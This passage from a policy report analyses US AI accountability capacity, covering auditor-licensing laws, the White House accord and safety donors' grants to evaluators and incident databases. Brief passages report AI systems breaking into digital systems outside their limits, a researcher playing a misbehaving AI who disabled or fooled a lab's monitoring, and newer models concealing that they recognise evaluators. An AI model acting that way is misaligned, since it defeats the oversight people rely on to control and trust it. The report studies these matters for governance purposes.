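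This is good evidence that one set of legal powers can serve both kinds of risk, but weaker evidence that one staff can. Two commissioners on a five-seat commission voted for the pricing orders. Their staff will have to understand the answers from nine companies as well as those from the AI developers, which takes much more work than sending the demands.

State attorneys general have used general laws in the same way. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state's courts, alleging that it had advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design endangered children and other vulnerable people. California's attorney general later sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. That suit, brought under the state's law against unfair business practices, seeks money and a court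 order to stop the practices, according to the Russian trade outlet Sostav, which relays a MediaPost report in *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. Courts have yet to decide whether these laws apply as broadly as the plaintiffs hope.

Lawsuits and investigations mostly start after an incident, though, which is too late for the worst harms. The prospect of them may still change companies' behaviour in advance. In its application to list on the stock market, Anthropic warned investors that the FTC investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, so the warning shows little more than that Anthropic's lawyers thought the possibility worth disclosing.

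Ferguson also co-chairs the White House task force on AI, which has told developers to report safety incidents immediately. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force's stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI. An official who holds both positions may learn of incidents sooner, but may find it awkward to sue companies that the task force is meant to help.

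### Supervising the auditors

A government that can't hire enough inspectors can instead supervise private firms that do the inspecting. Hadfield and Clark's proposal for regulatory markets, first released in December 2019, is the fullest version of this idea. The government sets an outcome, which can be a number, such as how often a bank approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring practices with an unjustifiable disparate impact. A private regulator gets its licence by showing it can achieve the outcome, and companies have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better tools, such as software that automatically samples a bank's transactions, and they doubt that the public sector would build these itself. They also say the model won't work in all circumstances.

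Their examples come mostly from everyday harms, which suit the mechanism best. A government can count fraudulent transactions or compare hiring rates, and withdraw the licence of a private verifier whose clients do badly. It can't count outcomes this way for catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics, so it would have to judge a verifier's methods instead. That takes more expertise, and governments usually turn to private verifiers because they lack it.

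American lawmakers have now produced several schemes of this general kind. This is where each stood in early December 2026.

| Scheme | What it does | Harms it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Voluntary state credential for expert AI auditors | Both, for any AI system | Law since September 2026; the state is still writing the criteria |
| California AB 1405 | Mandatory registration for anyone who audits AI controls that state law requires | Both | Law since September 2026; audits by unregistered firms become illegal in 2029 |
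| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits of frontier developers | Catastrophic risk | Law; audits begin in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Catastrophic risk | Introduced in July 2026; not law |
| White House accord | Companies promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Mainly models that act outside their limits | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |

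#### California

California's two laws come closest to shared supervision. Both apply to a "covered AI audit", which assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. This includes an audit of a frontier developer's safety framework, and also an audit of a hiring tool if a state law requires controls on it. The state decides who may perform these audits and under what rules, but neither law requires a company to have one.

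Under AB 1405, auditors register with the Government Operations Agency, California's administrative department. They must keep reports for ten years, may not audit their own earlier work, and may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit, according to the legal commentary site Mondaq. Each report must describe the audit's scope and limitations and what the company should fix. Licensed accountants count as already meeting some of these conditions. The rules are the same whatever the auditor is looking for. Shea Brown, who runs the algorithm-audit firm BABL AI and helped found an international association of algorithmic auditors, testified in favour of the bill, so people from the accountability field helped create a register that frontier auditors will have to join.

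SB 813 adds a voluntary upper tier, in which an auditor can apply to become an "independent verification organization" by demonstrating expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, lets the audited company pay the verifier at market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to go easy on a client, but a verifier that wants to be rehired still has a subtler incentive to be lenient, which was Scholl's complaint about credit-rating agencies.

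An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat it as a mitigating factor, which would give companies a reason to volunteer for audits. A rejected job applicant could also face a company with an official-looking report, so the quality of the agency's supervision matters to both camps.

The bill's text is neutral between the two kinds of harm, but the makeup of its working groups and its author's presentation of it favour catastrophic risk. The working groups that help write the criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies and "AI safety experts", while consumer, labour and civil society groups appear only on a list of bodies to consult "as appropriate". The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, presented it in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety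 Risks* as a response to AI systems that "pose real threats to humanity".

Governor Newsom went further in the same direction with Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September. It moved the deadline for the SB 813 criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the new date. It also brought forward the auditor registry, which AB 1405 had required by January 2029. The order asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on four measures for frontier models: placing verifiers inside the laboratories that develop them, independent checks of developers' safety frameworks, a government-verified "kill switch" and wider reporting of loss-of-control events.

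The legislature also cut a provision from SB 813 that, according to the California Assembly's analysis, counted an assessment against an "advanced safety standard" as a covered audit. A verifier who runs demanding tests that no state law requires is therefore working outside the scheme. *SB 813* (2026), by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, describes a January 2026 version, sponsored by Fathom, that would have created a dedicated AI Standards and Safety Commission. The final law gives the work to the Government Operations Agency instead.

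That agency will need staff. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's 2025 estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. Supervising private auditors in one state could therefore cost between half as much and as much as the whole federal testing center. Licensing auditors is cheaper than inspecting every company directly, but regulators still need the capacity to supervise them. New York City's hiring law also used independent auditors, and the city still missed most of the apparent violations.

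#### Illinois and Congress

Illinois chose a narrower law that requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and otherwise covers catastrophic-risk frameworks and transparency reports, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition advised on the bill's wording, so it isn't a neutral source, but the lawyer Jonathan Tam also describes the audits and says they start in 2028. The law doesn't directly benefit bias auditors. Virginia has so far only told a legislative commission to study licences for AI auditors and recommend a bill, which could come in early 2027.

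The federal FRONTIER Act would go furthest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with several co-sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer. The most detailed account of the text is *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from amuse on X, an opinion newsletter concerned about small firms. On its reading, large developers would publish a safety framework and be audited yearly on whether they follow it. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptable,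 even for models the company uses only in-house.

That second job would catch a company that promises little and keeps its promise, but it takes far more skill than checking compliance. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent.

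The campaign group Fathom praises the bill because the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate in practice. If that failure led to a catastrophe, revocation would come too late to prevent it. Fathom (2026) seems to recognise part of this problem, since it asks Congress to add tools for closing gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The newsletter raises a different concern, that a shortage of verifiers could delay a new company's product as effectively as a ban.

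Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and says third-party audits alone aren't enough. His plan would avoid the conflict of interest that comes with paid verifiers. It would also need a government testing body much larger than the current $10 million center, which has no permanent director.

Congress has been more willing to build capacity for catastrophic risk than for everyday harms. The AI Civil Rights Act, which would require risk reviews before companies use AI in areas such as jobs, housing and medicine, dates from 2024 and has not had a floor vote, Liu points out. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the Great American AI Act, released in June 2026, combined twice-yearly audits of four leading developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development,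 and House Democrats rejected it within hours. The freeze would have been a setback for advocates focused on present harms. The later FRONTIER Act kept the audits but displaced less state law. By late November none of the federal bills had passed, Tam reports.

#### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump described it as morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. In early December the companies and the task force agreed on dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each would settle minimum internal standards and aim to have an independent board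 committee review its compliance.

The controls are meant to keep models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways, which is the problem behind the summer's break-ins. The published commitments do not cover discrimination. No public authority checks compliance. A committee of the company's own board reviews it, and the company picks its own auditor, who does not need a licence. From 2029, auditors who work in California may need to register if their work also covers controls that state law requires.

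Voluntary standards can become rules, as Liu describes in cybersecurity. NIST published a voluntary security framework in 2014. Officials then rewrote the yearly audits of federal agencies to match it, and a 2017 order made agencies report on how they were applying it, with their technology budgets at stake. Contractors followed, and several states later gave companies that met such standards a defence in data-breach lawsuits. By contrast, a 2012 plan for voluntary consumer privacy rights never became law. Liu thinks the outcomes differed because the government could pressure its own agencies and suppliers but not the whole consumer economy.

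The federal government buys a lot of AI, including systems that screen people and systems built on frontier models. It could write the accord's minimum standards into its contracts and add a bias test for any product that makes decisions about individuals. Officials in each department would have to check both, and most departments are at least as short of AI specialists as the FTC.

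## What donors paid for

According to Premise 4, safety donors gave little to the infrastructure that present-harms advocates built. "Little" can mean a small share of a donor's giving, a small absolute sum, or a small sum relative to need. Suppose a foundation that gives away $200 million a year grants $1 million to a village clinic that costs $1 million a year to run. The grant is only 0.5% of the foundation's giving, but most people would call it a large sum, and it covers the clinic's costs for the year. If the foundation gave the $1 million to a hospital with a $50 million deficit instead, the share and the sum would be the same, but the hospital would still have a $49 million deficit.

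Need is the hardest of the three to check because it depends on the recipient's budget, whereas share depends on the donor's total giving. Recipients publish their budgets less reliably than donors publish their grants.

The premise also leaves open whether donors neglected a function, such as outside testing of AI systems, or the people who developed it. A donor that pays a new laboratory to test models for deception funds outside testing, but the researchers who spent years auditing face recognition may receive none of the money.

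### The grants on record

Coefficient Giving, the largest safety donor, was called Open Philanthropy when it made most of these grants. Many of them used money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants for wealthy donors to make. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the donor in its main 2024 and 2025 rounds.

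Apollo Research started with a grant from Open Philanthropy, whose *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* describes a plan to study how to evaluate whether models are safe, and in particular whether they deceive people. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* records a second grant eleven months later. Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records the grant that created CSET, the think tank where Arnold and Toner worked. Open Philanthropy's *Lee Foster LLM Misuse Database* concerns a record of attempts to misuse language models. The SFF figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

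| Component | Donor | Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and evaluations | Open Philanthropy | Apollo Research | Start-up costs | $1,535,480 | 2023 |
| | Good Ventures | Apollo Research | General support | $2,178,700 | 2024 |
| | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Apollo Research | General support | $251,000 | 2024 |
| | Survival and Flourishing Fund | METR | General support | $204,000 | 2024 |
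| | Survival and Flourishing Fund | METR | General support | $548,000, of which $428,000 only if other donors gave too | 2025 |
| | Open Philanthropy | Daniel Kang | Research on AI benchmarks | $680,000 over two years | Not stated |
| | Open Philanthropy | UC Berkeley | Red-teaming bootcamp | $100,000 | 2025 |
| Documentation standards | Survival and Flourishing Fund | AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research | General support | $184,000 | 2024 |
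| | Survival and Flourishing Fund | AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research | General support | $328,000, of which $100,000 only if other donors gave too | 2025 |
| Incident reporting | Open Philanthropy | Responsible AI Collaborative | Maintaining the AI Incident Database | $100,000 | Not stated |
| | Open Philanthropy | Lee Foster | Database of attempted misuse | $223,000 | Not stated |
| Regulator capacity | Good Ventures | CSET | Launch | $55,000,000 over five years | 2019 |
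| | Good Ventures | CSET | General support | $8,000,000 | 2021 |
| | Open Philanthropy | CSET | General support | $38,920,000 over three years | 2021 |

The table lists only some of the grants, so an organization missing from it may still have received one. Some grants fit their categories only loosely. The AI Standards Lab appears under documentation because standards specify what developers should write down, but SFF gave the money for general support. SFF did not list documentation as the purpose of any grant in either round.

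### CSET

The three CSET grants make up about 94% of the $108 million in the table. CSET put the last one at $42 million, about $3 million more than Open Philanthropy did, but either way the three grants total more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. That averages more than $14 million a year, which exceeds the current yearly budget of the federal center that tests AI models. The largest safety donor therefore appears to have spent a substantial amount on helping the American government understand AI.

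It is less clear that this money built regulator capacity. Open Philanthropy founded CSET to analyze policy on security and new technology, not to train inspectors. By 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff. Former employees had moved to the National Security Council, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and Congress, and current ones held fellowships in government. Baum had hoped for moves like these, but none of the offices CSET named inspects companies or enforces rules against them.

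A safety donor's funding of CSET also helped to pay for one of the clearest statements of the shared-capacity view, the six proposals for both camps that Arnold and Toner wrote while working there. Toner was CSET's director of strategy and foundational research grants at the time. Other foundations gave CSET much less. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $275,000 for CSET in October 2024.

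### The evaluators

Apollo, a group testing for catastrophic risk, received $3.7 million from Open Philanthropy in its first year, a substantial sum for a new organisation. That would pay for between 6 and 12 of the lightest frontier audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues give.

METR's money comes from a wider group. METR traces its first large-scale funding to the Audacious Project, a collective of donors housed at TED. In *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR said the money would go toward developing methods for assessing how well frontier systems act as autonomous agents, and toward helping companies and governments run the tests. Its other named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, SFF and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR does not name Coefficient Giving, but says it has many other supporters. It cannot accept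 donations from employees of frontier developers.

AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier auditing, does accept such donations, but only from employees who are not executives. At its launch in January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff and two years of work (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Its donors include Coefficient Giving, Fathom and an AI insurance company. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority, so Coefficient Giving must have given less than $3.75 million. Five AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had also offered free use of their models.

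AVERI does not plan to become an audit firm, so these ties matter less than they would for an auditor who signs reports. But its staff helped write the first standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessors, and want to write a stricter one. The people who set the rules for auditors therefore have some reason to avoid offending companies, even if the offers are worth little.

The developers pay for evaluation research more directly through the AI Safety Fund, which they set up with philanthropic partners in late 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at more than $10 million. The latest grants, chosen from more than 100 proposals, include one to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign for testing the cybersecurity risks of AI agents. Researchers evidently wanted to do more of this work than the fund paid for, though some rejected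 proposals may have been weak.

### The incident database

Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 to the Responsible AI Collaborative, the non-profit that runs the AI Incident Database, to support the database. It classed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. The grant is the best evidence against a blanket claim that safety donors neglected accountability infrastructure. The largest safety donor judged that a public record of mostly everyday failures belonged in its catastrophic-risk programme, and supporters of shared capacity would agree.

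Safety money also reached the AI Incident Database less directly. The database has listed Kit Harris as an observer on its operator's board and as its contact at Longview Philanthropy, which directs some of its donors' money toward catastrophic risk. The Digital Safety Research Institute's *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents* names CSET as one of the organisations in the collaborative. McGregor, who founded the database, now works at AVERI. Outside AI safety, the Mozilla Foundation included him in the 2023 cohort of its Technology Fund, which supports open-source projects.

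The database was still short of money. McGregor (2026) writes in *Funding the AIID* that it has operated on a tight budget for eight years while collecting more than 5,000 reports. It had more than 400,000 active users in 2025. In November of that year it sent out enough data to copy the database nearly 80,000 times, and its hosting costs jumped in December. He does not say how large the shortfall is, but a budget that a rise in web traffic can strain is probably small.

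McGregor doesn't blame donors, but he writes that philanthropic money is poorly suited to maintenance and invites anyone who disagrees to get in touch. Open Philanthropy said its grant was for maintenance. Foundations commonly prefer new projects to long-running ones, but a record of incidents is useful mainly because somebody maintains it.

His solution is sponsorship by companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services, beginning with a one-year trial led by one of them, Trustible. Sponsors would get early access to the data and "direct input into the development of the database". Because these companies sell protection against AI failures, they have an interest in which failures the database counts. This is a milder form of the conflict of interest that auditors have when the companies they audit pay them, and steady funding from a foundation would avoid it.

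### SFF's Fairness Track

In 2024 SFF devoted part of its process to present harms by creating a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track. Each had three outside advisers, called recommenders, and the main track had six. Each recommender states how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant, and Tallinn similarly states how much he wants to defer to each recommender. Software simulates many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn can adjust the result. The process favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that all of them like.

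The fairness recommenders accounted for $2.26 million, or 12%, of the 2024 round. Their choices included $365,000 for Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley who studies inequality, $326,000 for Brown University's AI Governance Lab, and $163,000 for a University of Rhode Island lab on machine learning in social settings. These three grants came to 4.5% of the round.

In 2025 the fairness recommenders included Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár, who compared the two fields' papers. SFF had expected the fairness track and the Freedom Track to account for $2 million to $4 million each. The fairness track accounted for $1.8 million, or 5% of a larger round, and the Freedom Track for $14 million. The largest fairness recommendation was $318,000 for GovAI, a centre that works mainly on advanced AI. The recommendation closest to algorithmic accountability was $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible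 AI Lab at Cornell.

The published figures don't show what caused the fall. The recommenders may have found few applicants they wanted to fund heavily, Tallinn may have deferred to them less, or accountability researchers may not have applied. Counting only the money for AI makes little difference to the Fairness Track's share. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts AI at 86% of the round, so the track received about 6% of the AI money.

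The figure is higher if it relies on how applicants described their own work. They could freely flag it as serving fairness, and those who did received $14.3 million in 2025, or 42% of the round. But three quarters of that money went to applicants who had also flagged freedom.

Some support for present-harms advocates also can't be seen from the track labels. Encode, the youth group that began by campaigning on bail algorithms, received $50,000 in 2024 and $516,000 in 2025. None of it came from the fairness recommenders, and nearly all of the 2025 money came from the Freedom Track. By then Encode was also campaigning on frontier AI, so the money supported a group that had moved toward the donors' concerns.

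### Foundations outside the safety field

Present-harms advocates had other funders. In November 2023 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar, launched a joint initiative on AI in the public interest. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* puts their combined investment at $200 million. That total covers a much wider agenda than audits and incident reports, so it doesn't show how much went to either. Still, the initiative meant that a safety donor could reasonably have thought somebody else was paying for this work.

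Mozilla's support for auditors was unusually specific. Raji ran its Open Source Audit Tooling project as a Mozilla fellow. The Mozilla Foundation planned the project in three phases: a survey of existing tools, a search for ways to fill the gaps, and public challenges or new products. The catalogue of audit tools by Ojewale and colleagues, which Raji co-wrote, is the kind of survey the first phase called for. Mozilla gave no budget in its description of the project, but wrote that auditors often worked with "meager resources". It also defined an audit broadly enough to include security and other safety problems, so the project was never limited to bias.

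The Center for Democracy and Technology's AI Governance Lab had similar backers. Biometric Update's *New public policy group forms to address AI risks* names the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment among the lab's funders, and lists AI auditing and safety protocols among the subjects it covers. None of the named funders is a safety donor, although the lab later produced one of the most careful analyses of third-party assessment.

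Even the accountability field's own funders sometimes make small grants. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual Report 2023* describes a €200,000 small-grants programme that supported seven new organisations, an average of under €29,000 each. Open Philanthropy's grant to the incident database was generous by that standard.

The two groups of donors also overlap. The Packard Foundation joined the 2023 initiative and supports METR. In Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023), the foundation says it wants to steer AI away from "both current and extreme harms".

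### How far "neglect" fits

The charge of underfunding fits incident reporting best. Open Philanthropy made two grants for incident databases, totaling $323,000. Its grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, also includes $5.4 million for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and $3 million for GovAI. Epoch AI, a research non-profit that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in an October 2026 entry in *Our Funding*. That is about 70 times the total for the two databases. The incident-reporting grants were small both in absolute terms and as a share of this donor's giving, and at least the AI Incident Database needed more.

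The same comparison weakens the charge that donors neglected measurement. Arnold and Toner wanted more investment in the science of measuring AI systems, and Coefficient Giving has spent tens of millions of dollars on an organisation that does some of this work.

Frontier evaluators received sizable sums, but at least some of them needed more. AVERI, a think tank rather than an inspectorate, with 14 planned posts, had 58% of its funding target when it launched. Regulator capacity is by far the best-funded component if CSET counts towards it. None of these grants went to an agency that can inspect and penalise companies, although a foundation can't simply set the FTC's budget.

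Documentation is hard to judge under any of the three meanings. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did much of the early work with their own staff, so documentation may have needed little charitable funding.

The charge is most accurate about who received the money. Only a few of the grants here went to researchers or groups from the accountability field, and nearly all of those were under $400,000. The main exception is Encode's $516,000 grant.

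### The reasons donors gave

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which had a January 2026 deadline, sought projects that help "mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI". It welcomed technical governance, policy and law, so an applicant could have proposed an audit standard, but would have had to argue that it reduced catastrophic risk rather than that it reduced discrimination.

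The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller pool that mainly supports early-stage work, has also narrowed its focus. EA Funds, which runs it, is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund for technical safety and AI governance, and expects only a small minority of grants to go to matters other than global catastrophic risk. EA Funds wants to back new organisations because it expects a great deal of philanthropic money to arrive soon and thinks the field has too few organisations to use it.

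The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) explains its spending on fairness in *S-Process Tracks*, which calls fairness and freedom crucial to humanity's survival and flourishing in the era of AI. A University of Southern California notice of the grants lists themes including wider representation in "power over AI governance" and abuses of power based on unfair discrimination. Audits of hiring software could qualify, but neither SFF's reason nor the listed themes mention audits, incident databases or regulators. SFF kept both the fairness and freedom tracks for 2026.

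Donors seldom publish rejections, so their reasons for declining a grant are much harder to find than their reasons for making one. A donor that didn't fund an audit registry may have reviewed a proposal and found it weak, or may never have received one. "Neglect" is a more accurate word for a donor that never considered the idea than for one that considered it and declined.

### What the records leave out

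Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants but withholds some when publicity could put people at risk, for example in sensitive political or legal settings. Grants for work on regulators abroad might be withheld, while a grant to a public incident database in the United States probably would not be.

General support is a bigger problem because grant records don't show how the money was spent. SFF's $548,000 grant to METR, for example, could have gone to tests, policy work or salaries. METR and AVERI also list their supporters without amounts, so outsiders can't work out what share of either organization's budget came from safety donors.

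A donor's total depends on which of its programmes are counted. Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy of SFF's home page, lists $41 million for 2024 and $35 million for 2025, about $76 million together. The two rounds above account for roughly $53 million of that. The Fairness Track's share of everything SFF organised in those years was about 5%. Calculating a comparable share for Coefficient Giving would require deciding which of its AI grants paid for accountability infrastructure, and the decision about CSET alone would change the result completely.

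Small grants and intermediaries are also easy to miss. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists 27 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund totaling $1.65 million. The average grant, about $61,000, could have kept a volunteer database running for some time. Humanity AI, a later coalition of American foundations, and the individual grant lists of Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar could add funding for work on present harms that none of these totals include.

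Tax filings don't fill the gap. Granted AI's *Responsible AI Collaborative* lists the operator of the AI Incident Database with $1 in assets and $1 in income, because its expenses appear in the accounts of a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles money for smaller groups. Grant databases also omit the time of volunteers, who produced much of the AI Incident Database's content.

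## Whether donor neglect caused the gap

Premise 5 holds only if larger grants would have given frontier governance more capacity. A village clinic, for example, may have no doctor because it can't afford a salary, because the state hasn't licensed it, or because no trained doctor will move there. A donor could pay the salary immediately and train a doctor over several years, but couldn't issue the licence.

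### Five conditions for growth

Brundage and colleagues say that expanding frontier auditing requires credible oversight of auditors, many more auditors, incentives that reach every frontier developer, clear liability rules, and research on making AI systems easier to audit.

Oversight mainly lacks legal authority. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation, and only a legislature can grant that power. In the meantime, they suggest that philanthropists and others fund public reports, at least quarterly, on how many auditors exist and how good their work is, though they expect the pressure from these reports to be limited. Oversight also lacks knowledge. In September 2026, Krywko reported that no standard existed for a rigorous audit.

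It is harder to tell whether donor neglect caused the shortage of auditors. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, said that its problem was talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR had about 35 employees, advertised salaries of up to $503,000 and later secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. But in an undated appeal for donations in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that recruiting was "to some degree, constrained by our fundraising", because AI companies' pay was rising so fast.

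Both statements can be true, because money can hire an expert away from another employer within months but takes years to add one to the total. AI companies are also recruiting outsiders who might have become auditors. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) reports that American professors of philosophy, political science and economics earn median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Kasirzadeh, who proposed treating all AI safety as one branch of engineering, has left academia for Google DeepMind. Funding training early would probably have helped, and funding it late helps less.

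Incentives depend mostly on law, though insurers and investors could also push companies to hire auditors, as Brundage told Kahn. Insurers are unsure whether their existing policies cover harm from AI, and they often need a government's approval to exclude it. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask governments to decide quickly on requests for exclusions. They doubt that markets alone would be enough, since a developer such as Safe Superintelligence may not be trying to sell anything yet. Legal duties also have a drawback, because organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio.

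Liability is also a legal problem. An auditor has far less money than the developer it audits, which might sue over a finding that hurt its share price. Auditors may therefore turn down the riskiest systems, which most need checking. Only legislators could enact the full safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues propose, but developers could promise, without waiting for a law or a grant, not to retaliate against good-faith testers.

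A shortage of money looks most plausible as an explanation for the gap in auditability research. Brundage and colleagues describe tests in which the evaluator never sees the company's model and the company never sees the evaluator's questions. Researchers have done this with a small language model, but the method must become much more efficient before it can work on frontier systems. Cryptographic certificates that could prove facts about a private model need similar work. A foundation could have funded either line of work years ago, but trying the results inside a frontier company would still require the company's consent.

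### Rival explanations

Lobbying explains the lack of laws better than it explains the lack of experts. Arnold and Toner wrote in 2024 that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, most of which had stalled. Forums led by Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, produced few concrete recommendations beyond more investment in AI. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* adds that researchers had proposed "countless frameworks" over the years, while legislators moved too slowly and figures in the Trump administration regularly dismissed regulation. If so, a shortage of policy ideas didn't hold Congress back, and safety donors had helped pay for those ideas.

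Birhane and colleagues describe a political fund, formed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. Grants for audits would not have countered that directly, because American charities may not campaign for candidates and may lobby only within limits. But donors may still share some of the blame, since a foundation could have paid for the coalition that Arnold and Toner wanted.

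Nobody has measured how much lobbying changed the outcome. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) recounts that an early draft of New York's RAISE Act required developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance, but the provision was removed before the governor signed the bill. Companies may have lobbied against it, or legislators may have doubted that there were enough auditors. California's legislators had that worry when they delayed the audits in their draft of SB 53. So a shortage of auditors can weaken a law, and companies that oppose the law can use the shortage as an argument.

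Companies' control of access limits even evaluators with money and staff. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers an assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. In a related exercise, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the role of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. An outsider with only a customer account could not have found that weakness. Any of the four companies could have refused access.

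Companies also influence what the public learns afterwards. METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from using its own AI. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. A bigger grant to METR would not have restored those passages.

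thezvi judges that OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive company information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk. Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. An evaluator paid by a donor instead of a company would still need the company to grant access.

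Immature measurement science is a weaker rival explanation, because research money can improve a science. Safety donors did spend on it, for example through Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI, but the models change faster than the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities they were testing were also becoming harder to measure. Steinhardt told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised who was asking, but that newer models no longer show this. He said his field doesn't really know how to solve the problem. More money before 2023 might have brought better methods sooner, though researchers could not have studied the newer models before they existed.

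Legislators' choice of scope also affects capacity, because an agency tends to hire for the work its law gives it. California's reporting duty mostly begins at death, injury or catastrophic damage. An office that might go years without receiving such a report has little reason to employ people who can analyse one, and any it did employ would get little practice. A duty that also covered smaller incidents would give the staff regular work. Donors can pay people to argue for a wider scope, but legislators decide it. A further limit is that outside testers, as Broadband Breakfast quotes Bogen saying, "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and most of those tools are legal.

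### If donors had started in 2020

Safety donors could have afforded to spend $3 million a year from 2020 to 2026, with $1 million for incident reporting and $2 million for training auditors. The total, $21 million, would have been about a fifth of what Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures gave CSET.

Each year, the incident money would have been ten times the one grant Open Philanthropy made to the AI Incident Database. It could have paid for permanent editors, a shared definition of a near miss and a confidential channel for engineers. But the database might not have learned of the Medicare breach any sooner, because OpenAI was slow to find it and then chose when to tell anyone.

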